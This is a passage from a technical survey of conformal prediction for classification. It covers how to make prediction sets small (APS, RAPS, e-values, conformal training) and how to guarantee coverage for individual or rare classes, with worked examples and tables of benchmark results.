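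In the example of easy and hard inputs, with 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, this predictor's sets have an average size of about 1.57. If the distribution were known, an average size of 1.5 would be enough. The extra 0.07 comes from guaranteeing coverage for every exchangeable distribution, and it shrinks to zero as n grows. Random tie-breaking matters here because there are only five possible scores. The usual conformal rule, which keeps all ties, gives an average size of 1.79 and coverage of 94.8%.

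The theorem does not rule out smaller sets from methods that are valid only for independent draws, as with the two coin tosses. It also does not address how the coverage is distributed across inputs.

Tibshirani and colleagues present their result as a simpler route to a known conclusion. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, had proved a version without inputs, where the task is to predict the next value in a sequence. Hoff averages the size of the region over a prior, which is a weighting of the possible distributions. The best score depends on how probable the new value is given the old ones under that prior, with less probable values scoring worse. A bad prior makes the regions larger but does not affect coverage. For example, putting all the weight on normal distributions still gives exact coverage for any distribution with a density. Tibshirani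 and colleagues point out that Hoff's result shows optimality among conformal methods but not among all valid ones, because Hoff compares only regions with the same coverage under every distribution.

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, prove that a prediction set has the smallest expected size exactly when the corresponding test is most powerful against a particular alternative. They use this to show that the inverse-probability score is optimal among all methods valid for exchangeable data. They mainly study "fuzzy" sets, which exclude each label at its own error level instead of a single α.

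### What an estimate costs

In practice the user has only an estimate of p(y|x). Conformal sets based on the estimate keep their coverage, but Koning and van Meer point out that they are optimal for the estimated distribution, not the true one.

The size of the loss depends on how well the estimates rank the pairs (x, y), because conformal sets depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities correctly for easy inputs but gives the hard ones 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, when the true values are 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18. The estimates for the hard inputs are badly overconfident, but all the pairs are still in the correct order, so the sets are the same as those the true probabilities would give.

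Suppose another model gives 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 on easy inputs and 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06 on hard ones. It ranks the labels correctly at each input, so its accuracy is the same 74%, but it ranks the second label on easy inputs (true probability 0.01) above the second label on hard inputs (true probability 0.32). Reaching 90% coverage therefore takes two labels on every input, so the average size is 2 instead of 1.5, and coverage is 90.5%. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of two models will give smaller sets.

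Sadinle and colleagues bound the loss under extra assumptions. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated probabilities. Then the chance that the estimated rule and the optimal rule disagree about the true label of a new input is at most a constant times

ε^γ + K √(log n / n),

where γ describes how much probability lies close to the threshold. The bound also holds for split conformal sets.

The second term shrinks quickly unless there are very many labels, but the first can shrink very slowly. For nearest-neighbour estimates, which average the labels of the most similar training examples, Sadinle and colleagues cite a rate for ε of about (log n / n)^(1/(2d)) when the inputs have d ≥ 3 dimensions and p(y|x) is smooth. With d = 10, halving ε would take about a million times as much data. This rate is for one type of estimator under weak smoothness assumptions, and other models may do much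 better on structured data such as images. Still, small sets depend on assumptions about the data that coverage does not need.

We also can't tell from a single estimated distribution how wrong it might be. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore start from a set of candidate distributions for each input, perhaps from several models trained on the same task. For example, if we know that label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1, then {A, B} contains the true label with probability at least 0.9. Their method chooses the probability of including each label to minimise the expected set size while reaching the target coverage under every candidate distribution. The guarantee requires the true distribution to be one of the candidates or a mixture of them, which the method has to check separately with data. If the candidates differ a lot, the sets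 have to be larger.

### Fixing the size instead

Sometimes the constraint is on size, for example when a person has time to check only five candidates. Chzhen and colleagues compare two versions of this problem. In *top-k* classification, every set has at most k labels, and returning the k most likely labels for each input gives the lowest error. In *average-k* classification, only the average size has to be at most k, so easy inputs can get fewer than k labels and hard ones more.

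The inequality from the Neyman–Pearson argument also solves the average-k problem. If a rule D has an average size no larger than that of a threshold rule C, then D's coverage can't be higher than C's. The best average-k rule is therefore also a threshold rule. Fixing the average size gives the same family of rules as fixing the coverage, and so the same curve of size against coverage.

In the example of easy and hard inputs, top-2 classification returns two labels for every input and has 90.5% coverage. Average-2 classification returns one label for easy inputs and three for hard ones, which gives 99% coverage with the same average size. Chzhen and colleagues found that average-k had a lower error rate than top-k on all three image collections they tried, though the gap varied.

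The average set size is easier to control than the error rate because it depends only on the inputs. A user can find the threshold from unlabelled data by counting how many estimated probabilities lie above it. In an experiment on ImageNet, Chzhen and colleagues found that the average size settled near its target with few additional images, while the error rate needed many more images and tended to be too high when the sample was small. The error rate was probably too high at least partly because they set its threshold from the plain sample frequencies, without conformal prediction's "+1" correction.

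If we fix the size limit k in advance, we can estimate the coverage from labelled data. This is harder when the limit depends on the input or the calibration data. We could raise α for each input until the set fits the limit, but the conformal guarantee applies only to an α chosen before seeing the data.

Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, tackle this with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. For a candidate label y and a positive score s, they use

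E(y) = s(x, y) / average of the n+1 scores, including s(x, y).

If y is the true label, the n+1 scores are exchangeable, so the ratio E(y) averages 1. A non-negative quantity with average 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so keeping the labels with E(y) < 1/α gives at least 1−α coverage. The backward method starts from the size limit and finds the smallest error level α̃ at which the set of labels with E(y) < 1/α̃ is within that limit.

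Koning and van Meer show an exact guarantee that the chance of a miss at each level α̃, divided by α̃, is at most 1 on average over the levels. They stress that this ratio can exceed 1 at particular levels. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) gives a simpler form, in which coverage is at least 1 minus the average of α̃. This form is correct if α̃ is constant, but it can fail if α̃ varies a lot.

For example, suppose there are two labels, a limit of one label per set, and a very large calibration set. On a tenth of inputs, the true label scores 10 and the wrong one scores almost 0. On the rest, the true label scores almost 0 and the wrong one scores 100. The average score of the true labels is then 1, so each label's e-value equals its score. The method always keeps the lower-scoring label, so coverage is 90%. But α̃ is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0.01 on the rest, an average of 0.019, and subtracting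 that average from 1 would give coverage of 98.1%.

The levels can also greatly understate coverage. In the example of easy and hard inputs, we use the score 1/p(y|x) with a large calibration set, and allow one label on easy inputs and two on hard ones. The average score is 3, and α̃ is 0.03 on easy inputs and 0.54 on hard ones. The average α̃ is 0.285, which suggests coverage of 71.5%, but these are the optimal sets with 90% coverage. If we instead fix α at 0.1 and keep the labels with E(y) < 10, the sets have an average size of 2 and 99% coverage, compared with 1.5 and 90% from the threshold rule.

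E-values depend on the actual values of the scores, not only their order, so the score that is optimal for ordinary conformal prediction can be a poor choice for them. Koning and van Meer also report that results with e-values of this form are very sensitive to the score. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), comparing the two approaches at a fixed coverage level is somewhat unfair, because e-values also allow the level to depend on the data.

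Users of the backward method can't compute the average of α̃ exactly, so they estimate it by treating each calibration example in turn as the new input and averaging the resulting levels. If those levels vary widely, checking the coverage directly on separate labelled data would be safer.

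## What does it cost to make set size follow the difficulty of the input?

The threshold rule gives the smallest sets on average, but in the example of easy and hard inputs it covers 98% of the easy ones and only 82% of the hard ones. A doctor who mostly sees hard cases would see errors far more often than the promised 10%. Raising coverage on hard inputs to 90% requires returning more labels for them.

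On a hard input the label probabilities are 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18. The two most likely labels cover 82%, so reaching 90% takes all three. Easy inputs still need one label, so the average size rises from 1.5 to 2. Part of this increase is waste, because three labels cover 100% of hard inputs and the target is 90%.

Randomising undoes some of the increase in average set size. On a hard input, the predictor returns the two most likely labels and adds the third with probability 4/9, which gives coverage of 0.82 + 4/9 × 0.18 = 0.90. On an easy input, it returns the most likely label with probability 0.90/0.98, about 92%, and an empty set otherwise. Coverage is then exactly 90% at every input, and the average size is about 1.68. Always returning the most likely label on easy inputs avoids the odd-looking empty sets. It raises the average size only to 1.72 and also raises overall coverage to 94%.

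### The adaptive score

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, turned this ideal rule into a conformal score, now usually called APS, for adaptive prediction sets. To score label y at input x, rank the labels by estimated probability, add up the estimates of all labels ranked above y, and then add a random fraction of y's own estimate:

s(x, y) = (sum of the estimates ranked above y) + U × (estimate for y),

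where U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each input. The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction, so the marginal coverage guarantee holds however bad the estimates are.

If the estimates are correct, the true label's score is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input. On a hard input, the true label is the most likely one 50% of the time, with a score between 0 and 0.50. It is the second most likely 32% of the time, with a score between 0.50 and 0.82, and the third 18% of the time, with a score between 0.82 and 1. The length of each interval equals the probability that the score falls in it. The same holds on easy inputs, so one threshold excludes the same fraction of true labels everywhere. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold is close to 0.9. The third label at a hard input then stays in the set when 0.82 + 0.18U ≤ 0.9, where U is uniform between 0 and 1.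 This happens with probability 4/9, as in the ideal rule.

No distribution-free method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage at every input, and APS gets close only if the probability estimates are good. The threshold rule needs the estimates to rank the pairs (x, y) correctly, but APS also needs their values to be accurate. For example, the model that is right on easy inputs but assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 on hard ones is overconfident, which did not harm the threshold rule. Under APS, the calibrated threshold rises to about 0.964, coverage is 96% on easy inputs and 84% on hard ones, and the average set size is 1.54. Overall coverage is still 90%, but most of the evenness between easy and hard inputs is lost.

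Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, notes that the marginal guarantee doesn't need the random number U, and found that APS consistently gave smaller sets when U was fixed at a tiny constant. The example suggests that the sets are smaller because fixing U loses the even coverage that APS was meant to provide. With U near 0, a label's score is just the total estimated probability of the labels ranked above it. A threshold of 0.5 then returns one label on easy inputs and two on hard ones. These are the same sets the threshold rule gives, so coverage on hard inputs is again 82%.

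Romano and colleagues tested how even coverage was across inputs by looking for the slice of the input space where it was lowest. A slice contains the inputs for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits, and it must hold at least a tenth of all inputs. In a simulation with ten classes, APS with the true probabilities reached the 90% target even in the worst slice, while the threshold rule fell well short. With estimated probabilities, APS came close to 90%, and its sets were only slightly larger than the threshold rule's. On handwritten digits, APS kept its coverage in the worst slice with a neural network's estimates, but every method undercovered there with a random forest's.

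Romano and colleagues also replaced the single split with cross-validation, scoring each example with a model trained without it. This uses all the data for both training and calibration, and it gave smaller sets than the single split on small datasets. The coverage guarantee is weaker, at slightly less than 80% for a 90% target, though coverage in the experiments typically reached 90%.

### Long tails

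APS adds a fraction of a label to the average set size when there are three labels, but it can add hundreds of labels to a single set when there are 1,000. Suppose a classifier gives its top three labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.08 and spreads the remaining 0.12 evenly over the other 997. If the threshold is 0.88, the set contains about three labels. If the threshold is 0.94, the set needs another 0.06 from labels with probabilities of about 0.00012 each, so it contains about 500.

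*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) argues that this happens in practice because the order of the labels far down the list is mostly noise. If 5% of the true labels in the calibration data lie deep in the tail, a 95% target forces the threshold up into the tail, and every uncertain image gets a huge set. Language models have far longer tails. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) reports a small experiment with a model that chooses among 256,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), in which APS sets averaged 847 tokens at a 90% target.

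The remedy of Angelopoulos and colleagues is RAPS, or regularised adaptive prediction sets, which adds a penalty to the APS score:

λ × (rank of y − k), or zero if the rank is k or less.

With k = 5 and λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01 to the sixth label's score, 0.02 to the seventh's, and so on. In the example with 997 tail labels, a threshold of 0.94 would admit about 10 labels instead of about 500. The calibration scores include the same penalty, so the threshold adjusts and the guarantee still holds. If λ is 1 and k is small enough, the sets never contain more labels than the fixed number of top labels that would reach the target. Plain APS lacks this property.

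Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20,000 validation images for calibration and another 20,000 for evaluation. They first rescaled each network's outputs to improve its probabilities, and chose k and λ from data. These are the average set sizes for four of the classifiers at a 90% target, as of 2020.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Fixed-size sets | APS | RAPS |
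|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

All three methods reached 90% coverage, but APS sets were several times larger than those of the fixed-size rule. Regardless of difficulty, the fixed-size rule chooses at random between two neighbouring sizes, such as two and three labels, to reach the target exactly.

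### Coverage by set size

Large sets could still be worth having if they gave the same coverage for every input. To check, Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped the 20,000 evaluation images by the size of their prediction sets and measured coverage in each group. If coverage were 90% at every input, they reason, it would also be 90% in each group. The table shows results for ResNet-152 with k = 5 and several penalties. The average sizes come from a separate run, so the average for APS differs slightly from the one above.

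| Labels in the set | APS (no penalty) | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 88% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 4–6 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 7–10 | 93% | 93% | 91% | no sets |
| 11–100 | 94% | 93% | 86% | no sets |
| 101–1,000 | 97% | 90% | no sets | no sets |
| Average size | 11.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

APS covered 97% of the images to which it gave 101 to 1,000 labels, so many of those labels were not needed to reach the coverage the user had requested. These 552 images were less than 3% of the total, but they contributed at least 2.8 labels to the average set size of 11.2. A light penalty makes the sets smaller and the coverage more even. A heavier penalty shrinks the sets further but makes coverage less even. With λ = 1, no set has more than five labels, and coverage is only 83% on images whose sets have four or five labels.

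This check has two weaknesses. First, the reasoning behind it assumes that the input alone determines the set, but the experiments used randomised sets. In the three-label example, the ideal randomised rule has 90% coverage at every input, yet its sets of zero, one, two and three labels have coverage of 0%, 98%, 82% and 100%. The table pools sizes 0–1 and 2–3, which brings both groups back to 90%. One random label also makes little difference in a set of several hundred, so the 97% is still good evidence of overcoverage. Second, a rule can pass without adapting at all. If every image gets five labels, there is only one group, and its coverage is the overall coverage.

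### Newer classifiers and newer scores

Jang and Lee (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, measured difficulty without using set size. They added slight random noise to each image and recorded how much the classifier's output changed, on the theory that it changes less for easy images. They sorted 20,000 test images by this measure into 50 equal-sized groups and reported the largest gap between a group's coverage and the target.

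Their comparison covers nine ImageNet classifiers, including ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer with 88.5% accuracy. The comparison also includes SAPS, a 2023 score that keeps only the largest estimated probability and otherwise uses ranks, so the noisy small estimates can't affect it. Their own method sorts the calibration images into difficulty groups and gives each group a separate threshold. The sizes and gaps below are for a 90% target, and averages are over the nine classifiers.

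| Method | Average size | Average worst gap (points) | Size, ViT-H-14 | Worst gap, ViT-H-14 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 1.47 | 30 | 1.03 | 43 |
| APS | 15.4 | 6.5 | 6.08 | 4.3 |
| RAPS | 2.62 | 15.5 | 1.26 | 16 |
| SAPS | 1.99 | 14.8 | 1.39 | 5 |
| Threshold rule by difficulty group | 2.39 | 5 | 1.30 | 4.3 |

For ViT-H-14, the threshold rule uses barely more than one label on average but covers only 47% of the images in its worst group. Separate thresholds almost close that coverage gap and add about a quarter of a label on average. Chance alone would produce the remaining 4-point gap, because each group has only 400 images and the table reports the worst of 50. Jang and Lee have an advantage because they use the same measure of difficulty to build their groups and judge the results. SAPS, which doesn't use that measure, comes almost as close on ViT-H-14 but leaves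 large gaps on several of the other networks.

Better accuracy has not solved the tail problem. APS sets averaged 13.8 labels with a 70%-accurate ResNet-18 and 34.6 with an 81%-accurate ResNet-50.

Boman's benchmark also includes newer architectures, but it averages set size over many error rates, from 0.1% up to the classifier's own error rate, so its figures can't be compared with sizes at 90% coverage. On ImageNet with the vision transformer ViT-B16, this average was 25.8 for APS, 11.4 for RAPS and 11.1 for SAPS, all with U fixed at a small constant. A much simpler score did better, with an average of 6.9. It measures the distance between the network's output for an image and the average output for calibration images of the candidate class. Boman used a single setting of the penalties, so tuning might narrow the difference. The distance score also takes its class averages from the calibration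 data, which the proof for split conformal prediction doesn't strictly allow. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and so no long tail, APS generally did better than RAPS and SAPS.

### Training the classifier for small sets

All these scores take the classifier as given. Conformal training, introduced by a method called ConfTr in 2022, changes the classifier instead. During training it runs a small imitation of split conformal prediction on each batch of examples and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

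classification loss + λ × (average number of labels above a target size).

Set size changes in whole labels, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so the method replaces the condition "the label is in the set" with an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. This smoothed version has no coverage guarantee. To get a guarantee, the user freezes the trained classifier and calibrates it in the ordinary way on fresh data.

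ConfTr applies the same weight λ to all classes. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) argue that this neglects rare classes, whose sets tend to be the largest. They give each class its own weight and update it during training, raising it if the class's sets are too large on validation data and lowering it if they meet the target.

Class-adaptive training helps most when the training data are unbalanced. On a version of CIFAR-100 with many rare classes, at 90% coverage and with the threshold rule's score, sets averaged 8.30 labels with ordinary training, 7.84 with ConfTr, 4.21 with the best earlier method and 3.03 with class-adaptive training. The average deviation of each class's coverage from 90% fell from 6.9 points with ordinary training to 4.5 with class-adaptive training. On the standard, balanced ImageNet, sets averaged 5.87 labels with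 ordinary training, 5.45 with ConfTr, 5.00 with the best earlier method and 4.99 with class-adaptive training. With the APS score on ImageNet, an earlier method gave smaller sets than class-adaptive training, averaging 4.56 labels compared with 5.01.

The classifiers in these experiments seem to have been weak. After ordinary training, they needed 2.96 labels on average for 90% coverage on balanced MNIST, where a classifier that is right 99% of the time should need about one. On ImageNet, ViT-H-14 needs 1.03 labels with the same score and no conformal training. Marani and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about rare classes than about how much a strong classifier would gain.

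### Does a small set mean that the model is sure?

People often read set size as a measure of uncertainty. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give a theoretical basis for this reading, at least for averages. They study how much the sets shrink when the classifier receives extra information, such as the fine detail missing from a blurred photograph.

Their starting point is a cost for each set: its size, plus 1/λ if it misses the true label (this λ is unrelated to the penalties above). Someone who knows the probabilities minimises the expected cost by keeping the labels with p(y|x) ≥ λ, which is the threshold rule again. A label that stays in the set costs 1 and a label left out costs p(y|x)/λ on average, so the lowest expected cost at x is

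the sum over labels of min(1, p(y|x)/λ).

If we average this over all λ between 0 and 1, each label contributes p + p ln(1/p). The probabilities add up to 1, so the total is 1 plus the sum of p ln(1/p). That sum is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. When extra information arrives, the 1 cancels, so the average fall in the total equals the Shannon information gained about the label.

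A conformal predictor works at only one coverage level, so only part of this average affects its set sizes. Zhang and Bates prove that the reduction in average set size lies between the reductions in cost at two values of λ, the calibrated thresholds with and without the extra information, up to correction terms for wrong probability estimates and calibration noise. Two features can therefore carry the same Shannon information but shrink the sets by different amounts. In one synthetic example, one feature helped more at coverage levels above 60% and the other helped more below.

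The difference also appeared when Zhang and Bates used each criterion to choose features one at a time. On CIFAR-100, choosing by the reduction in set size gave sets averaging 12.7 labels over the sequence of choices, against 13.8 for Shannon information, 12.9 for accuracy and 14.2 for random choice. They acknowledge that this advantage is partly expected, because the first criterion directly targets set size. The theory is looser for APS, because one correction term generally remains no matter how much calibration data there is.

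Average coverage is a poor guide to the reliability of a single set. With a 70% target, the threshold rule in the three-label example gives most hard inputs just one label, which is right only half the time. Empty sets are even harder to interpret. The threshold rule gives them to the hardest inputs, whereas randomised APS at a 90% target gives them to 8% of the easy inputs and none of the hard ones. A user who doesn't know which score produced an empty set can't tell whether it indicates doubt or near certainty.

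Set size is also a coarse measure of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) points out that with K labels it can express only K levels, a limit that matters most when there are few classes. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), a summary not tied to one error level recognised images unlike the training data better, on average, than set size at any single level, with both RAPS and SAPS scores. A user who wants to rank inputs by uncertainty can lose less information by comparing the labels' conformal p-values directly, because a prediction set records only which p-values exceed the chosen error level α.

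## Can coverage be guaranteed for every class?

Marginal coverage is an average in which each class counts in proportion to how common it is:

marginal coverage = sum over labels y of p(y) × (coverage among inputs whose true label is y),

where p(y) is the share of all inputs that have label y. A class that makes up 5% of the data can have no coverage at all while the overall figure stays at 90%, as long as the other classes reach 94.7%. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe a doctor whose software lists likely diagnoses from head scans. The sets contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, but they only ever list common and fairly harmless conditions. A brain haemorrhage never appears on the list.

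The smallest prediction sets that meet an overall coverage target tend to cover rare classes poorly, because a rare label seldom has a high p(y|x) at any input. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate this with two classes and a single measurement x. Class 1 makes up 95% of cases and class 2 the other 5%. The measurement is normally distributed in both classes, with mean −1 in class 1, mean 1 in class 2, and standard deviation 1 in each. At a 90% overall target, the rule that gives the smallest sets covers 94% of class 1 and only 9% of class 2.

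A class can also have low coverage because its examples are hard to classify. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar in size, but when Ding and colleagues ran split conformal prediction on 50,000 of its images with a 90% target, coverage was 89.8% overall, 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

### A separate threshold for each class

The remedy is to calibrate each class separately. For each label y, we take the n_y calibration examples whose true label is y and use their k_y-th smallest score as the threshold, where k_y = ⌈(n_y+1)(1−α)⌉. For a new input x, we keep y if s(x, y) is no larger than the threshold for y. We don't need to know the new input's true label, because we compare each candidate label with its own threshold.

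The general method, Mondrian conformal prediction, splits the calibration data into groups and calibrates within each one.

Setting a separate threshold for each class guarantees coverage for every class. Given that a new input's true label is y, the new example and the n_y calibration examples of that class are exchangeable, since reordering examples with the same label doesn't change their joint distribution. The rank argument for split conformal prediction therefore applies within the class, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. The thresholds for the other classes affect only which wrong labels enter the set.

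Averaging the per-class guarantees also gives marginal coverage. The proof doesn't depend on class frequencies, so the guarantee still holds if they change, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

Sadinle and colleagues prove that if we know the label probabilities, using a separate threshold on p(y|x) for each class also gives the smallest average set size among all rules with the required coverage in each class. In their two-class example, the rule for 90% coverage in both classes keeps label 1 when its probability is at least 0.92 and label 2 when its probability is at least 0.03. The average set size rises from 0.92 to 1.14 labels. About 24% of class 1 inputs get label 2 as well, and when label 2 appears in a set, it is the true label only 17% of the time. A doctor might accept that many false alarms for a dangerous disease but not for a trivial one.

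*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that, in the computer search for new drugs, a single threshold undercovers the minority class and that class-wise thresholds restore its coverage.

### The minimum number of examples

As with a single threshold, the threshold for class y is infinite if k_y exceeds n_y, and y then enters every set. This happens when (n_y+1)(1−α) > n_y, which simplifies to

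n_y < 1/α − 1.

Each class therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

With 1,000 equally common classes and a 90% target, this means at least 9,000 labelled examples, nine per class. Rare classes require much more labelling. If a class makes up one case in 100,000, we would have to label about 900,000 random cases to expect nine of that class.

Classes that meet the minimum can still have noisy thresholds. Ding and colleagues give the example of a class with 10 calibration examples, whose coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution. Its coverage falls below 80% with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. If 1,000 classes have 10 examples each, we should expect about 107 of them to have less than 80% coverage after any one calibration. The guarantee for each class still holds because it averages over calibration sets.

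*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) compares separate thresholds for each class with a single shared threshold on two image collections in which a few classes are very common and most are rare. Pl@ntNet-300K contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 covers 8,142 kinds of plants and animals. Most pictures of rare species go into training, which leaves 105 species in Pl@ntNet-300K and 606 in iNaturalist-2018 with no calibration examples. With a 90% coverage target, separate thresholds gave sets averaging 780 labels on the first collection and 7,430 on the second, too many for anyone to check. A single threshold gave sets averaging 1.57 labels on Pl@ntNet-300K, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less.

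The count of 421 is rough because 69% of the Pl@ntNet-300K species have fewer than ten test images. A species with one test image can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%.

### Pooling similar classes

Clustered conformal prediction, introduced by Ding and colleagues in 2023, pools calibration data across classes with similar score distributions. It uses part of the calibration data to summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90% point, and groups classes with similar summaries. It then uses the rest to compute one threshold per group. Ten classes with 10 examples each might form a group with 100 examples, enough for a fairly stable threshold.

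The clustered method guarantees 1−α coverage within each cluster. This guarantee extends to each class only if all the classes in a cluster have the same score distribution. If their cumulative distributions differ by at most ε at any point, each class has coverage of at least 1−α−ε, but users can't measure ε well for classes with little data. The evidence that the method improves coverage for individual classes therefore comes from experiments. On four image collections with 100 to 1,000 classes, it usually beat both a single threshold and a separate threshold for each class.

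The method also needs enough examples to decide which cluster a class belongs to. Classes with too few go into a leftover group, which uses the threshold computed from all the data. On Pl@ntNet-300K, most classes are too rare to cluster, so the results were almost the same as with a single threshold. Overall coverage was only 88.2%, which can happen because the leftover group has no guarantee of its own. Its rare classes can fall below the target coverage without common classes exceeding it to make up the difference.

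### Making it easier for rare labels to enter

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon start from a different target, *macro-coverage*, which is the plain average of the coverage of each class. A species with four photographs counts as much as one with four thousand. Adding label y at input x still costs one unit of size, but its contribution to macro-coverage is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y). By the Neyman–Pearson argument, the smallest sets for a given macro-coverage therefore keep the labels for which

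p(y|x)/p(y) ≥ t.

The ratio p(y|x)/p(y) is 50 for a species that makes up 0.1% of photographs and has a probability of 5% at some input, but only 9 for one that makes up 10% of photographs and has a probability of 90%. The *prevalence-adjusted* score is minus this ratio, with the classifier's estimate in place of p(y|x) and the share of training labels in place of p(y). Ordinary split calibration with this score gives an exact guarantee of marginal coverage. The gain in macro-coverage has been observed but is not guaranteed, and it depends on the quality of the estimates.

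The same paper also proposes interpolated thresholds, which are a weighted average of the single threshold and the class's own:

threshold for y = τ × (class threshold) + (1−τ) × (single threshold).

If the class threshold is infinite, the method replaces it with 1, the largest possible score. Suppose the single threshold is 0.85, so that a label must have an estimated probability of at least 0.15. With τ = 0.99, a species without enough calibration data gets a threshold of 0.9985, so its label is included when its estimated probability is at least 0.0015. With τ = 1, the label would always be included. Most rare species have estimates far below 0.0015 on most photographs, so lowering τ from 1 to 0.99 removes hundreds of labels.

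Interpolation has a weaker exact guarantee of at least 1−2α marginal coverage, or 80% for a 90% target. The interpolated threshold is never below the smaller of the two it combines. The true label's score exceeds each of them with probability at most α, so it exceeds the smaller one with probability at most 2α. Ding and colleagues construct an artificial case with coverage of (1−α)², or 81%, so the bound is nearly tight. In their experiments, overall coverage stayed at 90% or higher.

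This table gives their results with a 90% target. Its last column for each collection is macro-coverage.

| Method | Exact guarantee | Pl@ntNet-300K, average size | Pl@ntNet-300K, macro-coverage | iNaturalist-2018, average size | iNaturalist-2018, macro-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 90% overall | 1.57 | 52.5% | 10.9 | 84.9% |
| Separate thresholds | 90% in each class | 780 | 97.6% | 7,430 | 99.2% |
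| Clustered | 90% in each cluster | 1.57 | 51.3% | 8.4 | 84.5% |
| Prevalence-adjusted score | 90% overall | 2.57 | 75.5% | 11.3 | 87.5% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.9 | 80% overall | 2.24 | 67.1% | 16.8 | 89.1% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.99 | 80% overall | 3.95 | 78.5% | 31.1 | 92.4% |
| Interpolated, τ = 0.999 | 80% overall | 7.58 | 85.6% | 55.8 | 94.7% |

(The paper's main text gives τ = 0.99 for the sizes in the last row, so the exact weights are uncertain.)

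On Pl@ntNet-300K, the prevalence-adjusted score adds one label to the average set and cuts the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180. That seems very worthwhile for a plant identification app, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular species. For one endangered species with only four example images, the set never included the true name with either the usual score or the adjusted one.

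Users can also give extra weight to chosen classes. When Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk plant species, coverage of those species rose, the sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not clearly change.

Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, apply the rank penalty of RAPS only to common classes. This pushes common labels out of the sets, so the calibrated threshold rises and more rare labels enter. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet with the APS score, the coverage gap between common and rare classes fell from 2.18 to 1.11 points, and the average set shrank from 36.4 to 34.0 labels. The exact guarantee is again marginal. They also prove that some setting of the penalty gives a gap no larger than the standard method's, but a penalty that never applies already satisfies this, so the evidence for better balance comes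 from the experiments.

### An exact guarantee for macro-coverage

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, turn macro-coverage from a goal into a guarantee. They give each calibration example of class y the weight 1/(K × n_y), where K is the number of classes, so that every class has the same total weight. The threshold is the score below which a share 1−α′ of the total weight lies, where

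α′ = α − (largest weight of any single example).

A class without calibration examples counts as having an infinite score. With 330 classes, the largest possible weight is 1/330, so α′ is at least 0.097 for a 90% coverage target. This correction is a much smaller burden than the nine examples per class that separate thresholds require.

The proof swaps a new example of class y with a calibration example of the same class. Because examples within a class are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the probability that the new example is covered. The swap moves the weight of only one example, so it shifts the threshold by no more than the correction allows for. Macro-coverage then becomes the weighted share of calibration scores below the threshold, and that share is at least 1−α by construction.

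The experiments used reduced versions of the two collections, with 330 and 857 classes, so that each class had enough test images to measure coverage properly. On the 857 iNaturalist classes, with a 90% target, separate thresholds gave 94.0% macro-coverage with 206 labels per set. The weighted method gave 90.1% with 11.3 labels, or 7.5 with the prevalence-adjusted score.

The method works poorly when many classes have no calibration data. In the full Pl@ntNet-300K collection, 105 of the 1,081 species have none, and they make up 9.7% of the total weight. The method must treat these species as uncovered, so the rest would need about 99.7% coverage on average to reach 90% overall. If classes with more than 10% of the weight had no calibration data, every set would contain every label. Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow users to choose the class weights after seeing how many calibration examples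 each class has. Users can then give missing classes less weight or none, but this weakens the guarantee for those classes.

Macro-coverage is still an average, so with a 90% target, a tenth of the classes could have no coverage. The doctor worried about haemorrhages needs a separate threshold for that diagnosis, even if the other diagnoses share one.

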